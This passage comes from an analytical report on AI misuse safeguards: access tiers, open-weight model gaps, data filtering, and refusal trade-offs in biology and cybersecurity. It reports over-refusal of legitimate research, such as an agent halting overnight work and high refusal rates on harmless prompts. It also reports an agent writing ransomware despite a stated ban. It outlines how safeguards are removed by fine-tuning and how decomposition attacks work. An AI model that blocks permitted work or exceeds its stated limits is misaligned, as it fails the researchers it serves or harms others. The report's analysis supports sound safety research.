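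OpenAI at least receives its own signal, but it can't tell from the signal alone whether the alert is a false positive. An honest customer can clear itself by sharing the content, unless confidentiality rules prevent it. A law firm that can't share a client's documents may therefore look much like an attacker who refuses to. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it.

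Providers can also protect privacy by analysing users in groups. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, produces aggregated findings about how people use Claude. A tool like this might show that questions about a certain toxin had doubled in a month without identifying anyone who asked. That could help a company improve its classifiers, but not decide which account to suspend. Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended.

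When a signal isn't enough, OpenAI can get more evidence through an arrangement called Safety Retention. This lets it end a customer's zero retention on particular models if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then store the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move to another provider.

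## Downloadable models and information already public

An attacker who loses a hosted account can download an open-weight model instead of finding another provider. They can run it on their own or rented computers, where nobody verifies their identity or logs their requests. Identity checks, access tiers and monitoring work only because requests pass through the provider's machines.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish a model's weights (its learned parameters) can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, control who has access, or withdraw the model.

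A downloaded model keeps its own refusals, but users can remove them by training the model further or editing its weights directly. Attackers may not need to remove them. CAISI, the NIST center that grew out of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested.

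A developer can still use access tiers before it publishes a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave its next model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, that tier lasted two weeks before Z.ai released the weights to everyone.

A published model cannot be recalled, so its developer has to consider in advance how attackers could modify it. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in biology.

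Open weights also help people whom hosted services exclude. A law firm can run a model without sending client files to anyone, and a scientist without an institutional account can ask about viruses. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which two researchers asked several models to research how saponin, a plant compound, helps strip human cells from clinical samples before DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% each and Opus 5's answer at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. A test with one question and one grader is too small to rank the models, but it shows that a researcher who is refused can turn to an open-weight model, where the provider that refused them can't see what they do next.

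### How far open-weight models trail

The protection an access tier provides depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open models by how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of AI ability on December 3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models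 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in October.

| Field and source | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General, US models only, Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General, Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
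| Cybersecurity, Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These tests differ, so the October figure doesn't mean the cyber gap widened after July. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, even by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a coding test Z.ai couldn't have seen.

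A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the most capable US models built exploits that could run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 built none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

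Attackers can make up for some of this weakness by trying more often. AISI estimates that a long run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs, though extra attempts don't help with a step the model can never complete.

No one seems to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models trail the frontier in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The nearest comparison is CAISI's science testing, in which GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading US models scored between 79% and 83%. The difference was much larger in exploit development, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the US models scored between 38.1% and 57.2%. Open-weight models may therefore be closer to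 the frontier in biology than in hacking, but olympiad problems don't test whether a model can troubleshoot a failing experiment.

### What a delay of some months is worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. The value of that time depends on how fast they can fix flaws. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws in a popular program, and an open-weight model will find the same flaws when it catches up. If the program's maintainers ship 150 fixes a month, a four-month lead lets them fix 600 flaws and leaves 400 for attackers, while a seven-month lead lets them fix all 1,000. If they could ship only 20 fixes a month, the extra three months would allow just 60 more fixes. A two-week head start like the one Z.ai gave its partners would allow about 70 fixes at the faster rate.

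The lead starts when the closed model comes out, so slow vetting shortens it. A security firm that waits six weeks for approval loses more than a third of a four-month lead.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies could use some of their preparation time to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

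In biology, a few months is a short time to develop a vaccine or persuade every DNA supplier to screen its orders. But each new closed model starts another delay, so an access tier can keep the most dangerous current abilities from most attackers, even though it can't keep any particular ability from them for long.

### Filtering the training data

The main alternative to restricting access is to remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model has less dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak or an edit to the weights to uncover. This protection applies wherever the model runs, but the developer can't make an exception for a vaccine researcher.

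In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering dual-use biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched the training documents for related terms, and more than 90% contained too few to need further review. A classifier could then identify which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents.

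The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. When developers train a finished model to refuse or forget, fine-tuning usually undoes that training within a few hundred steps.

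A filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so a web search could replace some of what the filter removed. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Filtering can also leave much of the knowledge in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and left its useful abilities intact.

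### The 2026 study of protein models

Filtering matters even more for specialised biology models, which have few other protections. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of notable frontier language models but only 1.4% of other notable biological models. Developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason it is safe to publish the weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

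In October 2026, AISI and its partners published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which tests that reasoning. They trained versions of ESM-2, a model that processes a protein's chain of amino acids much as a language model processes text, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on the full set of proteins and others on sets with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

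The team compared the models on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting how mutations affect a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data removed about two-thirds of the benefit of scale for viral proteins and almost none for other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' mutation predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the laboratory ranking. The filtered models' predictions improved by only 0.071. For non-viral proteins, the unfiltered and filtered models improved by 0.232 and 0.231, respectively. The estimate for viruses is uncertain, and the filtered models may have kept anywhere from 13% to 60% of the improvement.

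Most of the performance lost to filtering was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models were best at those. Filtering hardly changed the largest model's mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average could mislead readers about how well the filter covered other viruses.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and would cost $47 to $79. Recovering the 650-million-parameter model would cost about $15 at the same rates. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of the largest model's original gap in viral mutation prediction.

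Undoing the filter took more computation on larger models. The 650-million-parameter model was about four times as large as the 150-million-parameter one, but restoring its skill at filling in hidden amino acids took at least nine times as much computation. Even if the cost rose only in proportion to size beyond 3 billion parameters, undoing the filter on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would discourage a hobbyist but not a government. This estimate is a guess, because Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model and trained each version once. Their tests also measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

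### How the two studies compare

O'Brien and colleagues presented filtering as a promising defence, while the protein study found that the protection didn't last. The two studies differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Protein, up to 3 billion parameters |
| Material removed | Text about dual-use biology | Viral proteins |
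| Effect on other abilities | No loss observed | Little or none |
| Fine-tuning | Resisted up to 300 million tokens | Recovered within 1.4 billion tokens |
| Estimated cost of an attack | About $50 | At most $79 |

The $50 figure is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for one of the earlier study's fine-tuning runs. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that are even easier to remove, and filtering did very well by that standard. An attacker cares about the total price, which is under $100 in both cases.

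The price doesn't include the skill and data an attacker needs. Anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases, but a good collection of text about biological threats might be harder to assemble. A novice may not know how to fine-tune a model. But only one skilled person has to do it, because they can then publish the restored model for everyone else.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or the data. Controlling data looks promising because their models didn't become good at a virus family without examples from it. Data controls can't work for sequences that are already public, but they might work for new experimental results that link a virus's genes to how it spreads.

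A developer could also combine filtering with access tiers. Some researchers train a model so that its dangerous knowledge is stored in a small set of parameters, similar to the expert modules Wybitul proposed. The developer can host the full model for vetted users and publish a version without those parameters. People could presumably still fine-tune the published version, but vetted scientists would at least keep access to the knowledge.

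### Whether public information makes restriction pointless

Opponents of restrictions often point out that the information is already in libraries and online. For a single fact, such as which viral proteins antibodies recognise, they are usually right, because a model that repeats it adds almost no risk.

The argument that information is already public is weaker when a model does more than repeat it. The Firefox fixes were public, but an attacker still had to work out how to exploit the flaws they revealed. That used to require an expert, and GLM-5.3 did it for about $1,000. In biology, a model might explain a difficult paper, pick the most relevant of a thousand methods, or diagnose a failed experiment. The diagnosis can't be found in a library because nobody has written about that particular failure. Picking out the most relevant methods could create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard,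 even if all of them are public.

All of this assumes the model's advice is good. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations from a 2025 trial in which novices used language models for laboratory work. The models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and some novices might have done better with a published protocol. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is poor evidence that today's models add nothing.

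Sceptics can also argue that information was never the main obstacle, because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. If this is right, an attacker's main difficulties are knowing what to do and getting the materials, and a model can help with the first. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of a bioweapon or will within two to three years. But a survey measures opinion, and the experts may be relying on the same limited evidence as everyone else.

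The saponin question complicates the case against restriction. Quick asked for a summary of published research, so if public information made a model redundant, the refusal would have made almost no difference to Quick. An opponent of restriction could reply that a model saves a busy scientist a day of reading, while an attacker with months to spare can do the reading. The disagreement is then about whether models only save time or let people complete work they would otherwise fail at.

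An experiment could test this with a harmless laboratory task and three groups of novices. One would have only the internet, another would also have the best open-weight model, and the last would have the internet and a restricted model with its safeguards off. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Share of novices who succeed | Internet only | With open-weight model | With restricted model |
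|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Result B | 10% | 12% | 30% |

The restricted model triples the success rate in both results, so the argument that the information is already available in libraries fails. But in Result A, an attacker can get three-quarters of that benefit from a downloadable model, and restricting the hosted model withholds only the remaining five percentage points. In Result B, the restriction withholds almost all of the benefit. If all three groups did equally well, opponents of the restriction would be right about that task.

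Exam-style tests can't settle the question as well as this experiment can. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the measurements in biosecurity evaluations are from an estimate of real risk. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as new open-weight models came out, because a Result B could become a Result A within months. Cybersecurity researchers can run a similar comparison much faster, since they can test an exploit on a computer in minutes.

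## Weighing harm prevented against usefulness lost

An uplift experiment can show how much a model helps an attacker. To decide whether the model should answer a question, a provider also needs some idea of how likely the user is to be an attacker and how much an honest user would lose from a refusal.

### A rule for when to refuse

Let p be the probability that the person asking is malicious, H the harm that the answer adds if they are, and B the benefit of the answer to a legitimate user. Answering has an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H, while refusing has neither. The provider should refuse when the expected harm is larger, which happens when:

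p > B / (B + H)

Suppose B is 1 and H is 10,000, so a single misuse cancels 10,000 useful answers. Suppose also that 5 in every 10,000 people who ask are malicious, so p is 0.0005. The threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Since p is about five times the threshold, the provider should refuse, even though 99.95% of the people it turns away are honest.

Now suppose the provider checks credentials, and 5% of malicious users and 80% of legitimate ones pass. Out of a million people, 500 are malicious and 25 of them pass, along with 799,600 legitimate users. Among verified users, p is therefore about 0.00003, which is below the threshold, so the provider should answer them. But if H were 1,000,000, the threshold would be about 0.000001, and the provider should refuse verified users too. Answering them would be justified only if the check stopped all but about one in 625 malicious users while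 still passing 80% of legitimate ones.

These numbers are illustrative, and H is the one that providers know least about. It is the damage from an attack multiplied by how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of success. If an attack does as much damage as a billion useful answers do good, an answer that raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000 has an H of 10,000, and one that raises it by 1 in 1,000 has an H of 1,000,000. The rule leads to opposite decisions about verified users in these two cases, and no trial with a few hundred participants could detect the difference between them.

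B and H also depend on what people could get without the answer. If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, H is close to zero. A good fallback from the provider justifies stricter limits on the stronger model. If the fallback gives an honest user 70% of the benefit and an attacker nothing useful, the honest user loses only 0.3 when the stronger model refuses. The threshold then falls to about 0.00003, roughly the threshold for verified users in the example.

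The rule can fail when a provider applies it to each question separately. The question about viral surface proteins has an H of almost zero by itself, so a provider following the rule would answer it, along with every other question in a decomposition attack. The provider has to estimate H for the whole project the questions might belong to, which is harder.

### What BioTIER found

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has built a test that measures over-refusal and under-refusal together. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 prompts to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand in three sets, and each prompt passed three rounds of review.

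| Set | Prompts | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, getting around the screening of DNA orders | Only researchers testing whether developers have removed the knowledge |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General methods of virus engineering, measuring the amount of a pathogen | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
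| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and high-level or widely known facts about risky topics | Everyone |

The team gave each model each prompt ten times. They counted a refusal if the provider's filter blocked the request, or if the model declined or gave only generic information. When the filter didn't block the request, a jury of three small models judged whether the response was a refusal.

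An unverified user shouldn't get answers to the 398 prompts in the Catastrophe Avoidance and dual-use sets. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok reasoning models refused between 65% and 80%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%.

Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models that had done best on the restricted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, and the other cautious Claude models refused between 10.6% and 13.7%. Most of these refusals were on topics close to the restricted ones, such as biosafety or the history of bioweapons, and few were on general biology.

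SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the trade-off is real but limited, and that defining the boundary better would reduce it. One result from July supports this. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its refusals of restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, and its answers to harmless prompts had barely changed. Over the same weeks, refusals of restricted prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, but neither model became noticeably more helpful on the harmless prompts.

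BioTIER probably understates what professionals lose. It treats a refusal as correct for all 149 dual-use prompts because it assumes the user is unverified. A vaccine researcher may ask one of those questions to measure the virus in a sample, but a refusal would still improve the model's score. The results for Claude also stop at Opus 4.8, so they don't include the much broader biology filter that Anthropic launched with Fable 5.

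The test has other limits. It records whether a model gave a substantive answer but not whether the answer was right, and the team didn't try jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English. One topic, which SecureBio keeps secret, accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

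### Other tests of over-refusal

Tests built around professional work find much more over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three protein-design requests. Each group asks for the same kind of work on three different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a serious pathogen such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. For example, one group asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The harmless target is EGFR, which many cancer drugs act on, and the most dangerous is a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

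Because only the target changes, the difference in refusals shows how well a model distinguishes risk. Weidener and colleagues subtract the share of harmless requests refused from the share of dual-use requests refused, which gives 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, refusing 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the dual-use ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all the dual-use requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.671. Two versions later, Opus 4.7 also refused all the dual-use requests, but it refused 76.6% of the harmless ones, so its score fell to 0.234. On this test, the added strictness made the model less useful to honest users without blocking any more dual-use requests.

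The table compares these results with BioTIER's, using the first run for models that SecureBio tested twice.

| Model | BioTIER: restricted prompts refused | BioTIER: harmless prompts refused | RefusalBench: harmless protein-design requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
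| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | About 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Under 30% | About 2% or less | 91.5% |

GPT-5.5's refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. It would rarely refuse a student's biology questions but would refuse a protein designer's requests more than half the time. Kimi K2.6's results are harder to believe, because it answers most of BioTIER's dangerous prompts but refuses nine in ten requests about harmless human proteins. One of the tests may have picked up a filter or fault in the service it used to reach the model.

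*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which can fail at any step of a long task. It ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task, similar to work on antivenoms, asks for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent has to inspect an attached file to learn that the protein is toxic.

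The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which seem to have reacted to words such as "pathogen". GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. The hazardous tasks were written to avoid such words, so the comparison puts filters at a disadvantage by design. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that the right refusal rate for the routine tasks is zero, since some of the published research has dual uses.

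Open-weight models can over-refuse too. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across several kinds of harm and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. It therefore does not comply with nearly a fifth of harmless requests.

In cybersecurity, the best data on real requests comes from older models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, including 43.8% of requests for help strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware.

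The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students indicated they had permission, by mentioning the competition or their defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the same prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised, but they are also more likely to refuse honest people who explain themselves.

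Refusal rates in cybersecurity vary as much as they do in biology. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), six models refused at most 5% of offensive tasks in simulated production systems, while GPT-5.2 refused 62%. The six included Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before Anthropic's broad cybersecurity classifiers.

### Complaints from biologists and security researchers

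Individual complaints show what users lose when a model refuses, but they can't show how often this happens. One researcher started the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* after leaving OpenAI's Codex working overnight before a deadline. Codex stopped with a warning about biological research, and gave the same warning when the researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. In the same thread, a diabetes researcher complained that GPT-6 Astra paused for an extra check on every turn. Another user couldn't get a finished manuscript proofread for spelling.

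A refusal can deprive a user of more than one answer. If an agent stops at midnight, the user loses the rest of the night's work, and a researcher who can't predict when it will stop may give up using it for urgent work. B in the decision rule should include these losses, but none of the refusal tests measures them.

Security researchers have similar stories. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April about new configuration options for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later for dual-use work. The approval came with a warning that ransomware was still off limits, but Claude Code then wrote ransomware.

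Helton's experience is also an anecdote, and Anthropic has since divided the program into tiers with stricter checks. But in Helton's case, approval removed an unnecessary block and apparently a necessary one as well.

### How much models help

To estimate the harm prevented, a provider first needs to know how much an unrestricted model would help. The table shows the largest recent trials with a comparison group.

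| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology, June to August 2025 | 153 novices | Models and internet, or internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | Classifiers off |
| Biology on a computer, published February 2026 | 57 novices | Models and internet, or internet only | Accuracy of over 17% with models, about 5% without | On |
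| Penetration testing, published November 2026 | 40 testers in 20 matched pairs | One model, or no model | Average score of 65.95 with the model, 26.75 without | A model chosen partly because it rarely interrupts security work |

In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory working on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher or protocols and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Only 4 of the 77 participants who could use LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who could not.

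So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a doubling.

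Models helped far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, including virology troubleshooting and programming for biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so some of the novices were making the answers worse.

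The two trials' results may differ because of the work involved. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), draws the same contrast and suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. The models in both trials were about the same age, so newer models can't explain the gap.

Smaller studies suggest that uplift grew as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two controlled studies from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift. In a 2025 trial, the uplift ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.

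*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people with prior penetration testing experience. Each had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. Half could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other half could use no language model. For each security flaw a participant demonstrated, experts awarded 1 to 8 points based on its severity.

The person with the model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found flaws on the company's internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without. The model working alone scored 76, higher than the average for either group, but never reached an internal machine. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone without the model, so the model improved ordinary testers' results more than it raised the best result.

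A tester who finds nearly three times as many flaws can protect a client better, but a criminal with the same experience could also do more damage. The trial therefore suggests that B and H are both substantial in cybersecurity, but it doesn't show which grows faster.

The trial also showed a kind of harm that the decision rule leaves out. Participants were allowed to attack only certain machines, but 15 of the 20 people with the model went outside that limit, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with the model made 505 such attempts, most of them by four people, and the other group made 8. None of these participants was malicious, and vetting does not prevent accidents like these. A provider should subtract the harm they cause from B.

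### Whether restrictions stop anyone

These trials measure how much models help people, but none compares the same model with its safeguards on and off. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the classifiers off, so it shows what people could do if restrictions failed. Yu and colleagues chose a model that would seldom interrupt the participants.

Zhang and colleagues come closest, because their participants used models with safeguards. Of the participants given models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure is based on written comments, so it would include anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. The study also had no group using unrestricted models, so the researchers couldn't tell whether safeguards had lowered scores without participants noticing. Still, the participants improved greatly on dual-use tasks, so the safeguards of mid-2025 didn't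 remove most of the help. Providers have since added much stricter biology filters.

Tests such as BioTIER and the bug bounties show that restrictions can block answers, but this prevents harm only if the person can't get equivalent help elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts. Some of those answers may have been wrong or useless, and an older model may be no substitute for a frontier one on a difficult problem. But a person who only wants the kind of information those prompts ask for can get an answer by switching models.

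The few real cases give mixed evidence on whether blocks prevent harm. Anthropic's blocks seem to have limited the bird flu researcher to clerical help, but the covert platform in the chikungunya case sent its biology questions to other companies.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Suppose unrestricted models led to one serious biological attack every 20 years on average. Even with no safeguards, there would be about a 95% chance of a given year passing without one. Providers would need decades of data to see whether their restrictions reduced the number of attacks, and the models would change completely in that time.

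The experiment proposed earlier, on open-weight and restricted models, would give better evidence if it had a fourth group. This group would use the restricted model with its safeguards on, and could switch to other models when blocked. The difference in success between this group and the one with the safeguards off would be the harm prevented, at least for that task and kind of person. The researchers could also give both versions of the restricted model to honest professionals with ordinary work to do, and measure how much the safeguards slow them down. A provider could then compare the harm prevented with the usefulness lost.

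### When access tiers improve both sides

A tier can reduce both kinds of error if it separates malicious users from honest ones better than the text of their requests does. The table uses the decision rule's first example, in which 500 of a million people are malicious and H is 10,000. The net benefit is the number of honest users who get an answer minus 10,000 for each malicious user who gets one.

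| Policy | Honest users answered | Malicious users answered | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 999,500 | 500 | −4,000,500 |
| Answer half, with no ability to tell users apart | 499,750 | 250 | −2,000,250 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only verified users | 799,600 | 25 | 549,600 |

The tier helps 60% more honest users and 90% fewer attackers than answering half of all requests would. This comparison is fairer to text filters than it may look, because most agents in BioSecBench-Refusal refused routine research more often than hidden hazards.

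Compared with refusing everyone, the tier lets 25 attackers through. This is the relevant comparison for a provider that already blocks a whole field, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. For that provider, opening a tier increases the risk, so it has to argue that the benefit to honest users is worth it. If H is 1,000,000, those 25 attackers would do 25 million units of harm, against a benefit of about 800,000.

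A company's own figures seldom measure both harm prevented and usefulness lost. OpenAI's Daybreak tests, for example, counted completed requests but not attackers who were approved for access. Marshall and colleagues recommend an access tier for the dual-use questions in BioTIER, but warn that users may share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise staff, and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

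An access tier works no better than random selection if malicious users pass its check as often as honest ones, as they might if they are real scientists with real jobs. In that case, p is still 0.0005 among verified users, and under the rule, the provider should refuse them. If it answers them anyway, it helps 400 attackers while excluding 199,900 honest people who only lack a document.

Even a good check puts people who can't pass it at a disadvantage. In the original example, 475 malicious users and 199,900 honest ones fail or never apply. Among them, p is about 0.0024, nearly five times as high as before the check. The virologist in Taiwan whose university has no institutional account now belongs to a group with a higher share of malicious users, despite being no more dangerous than before.

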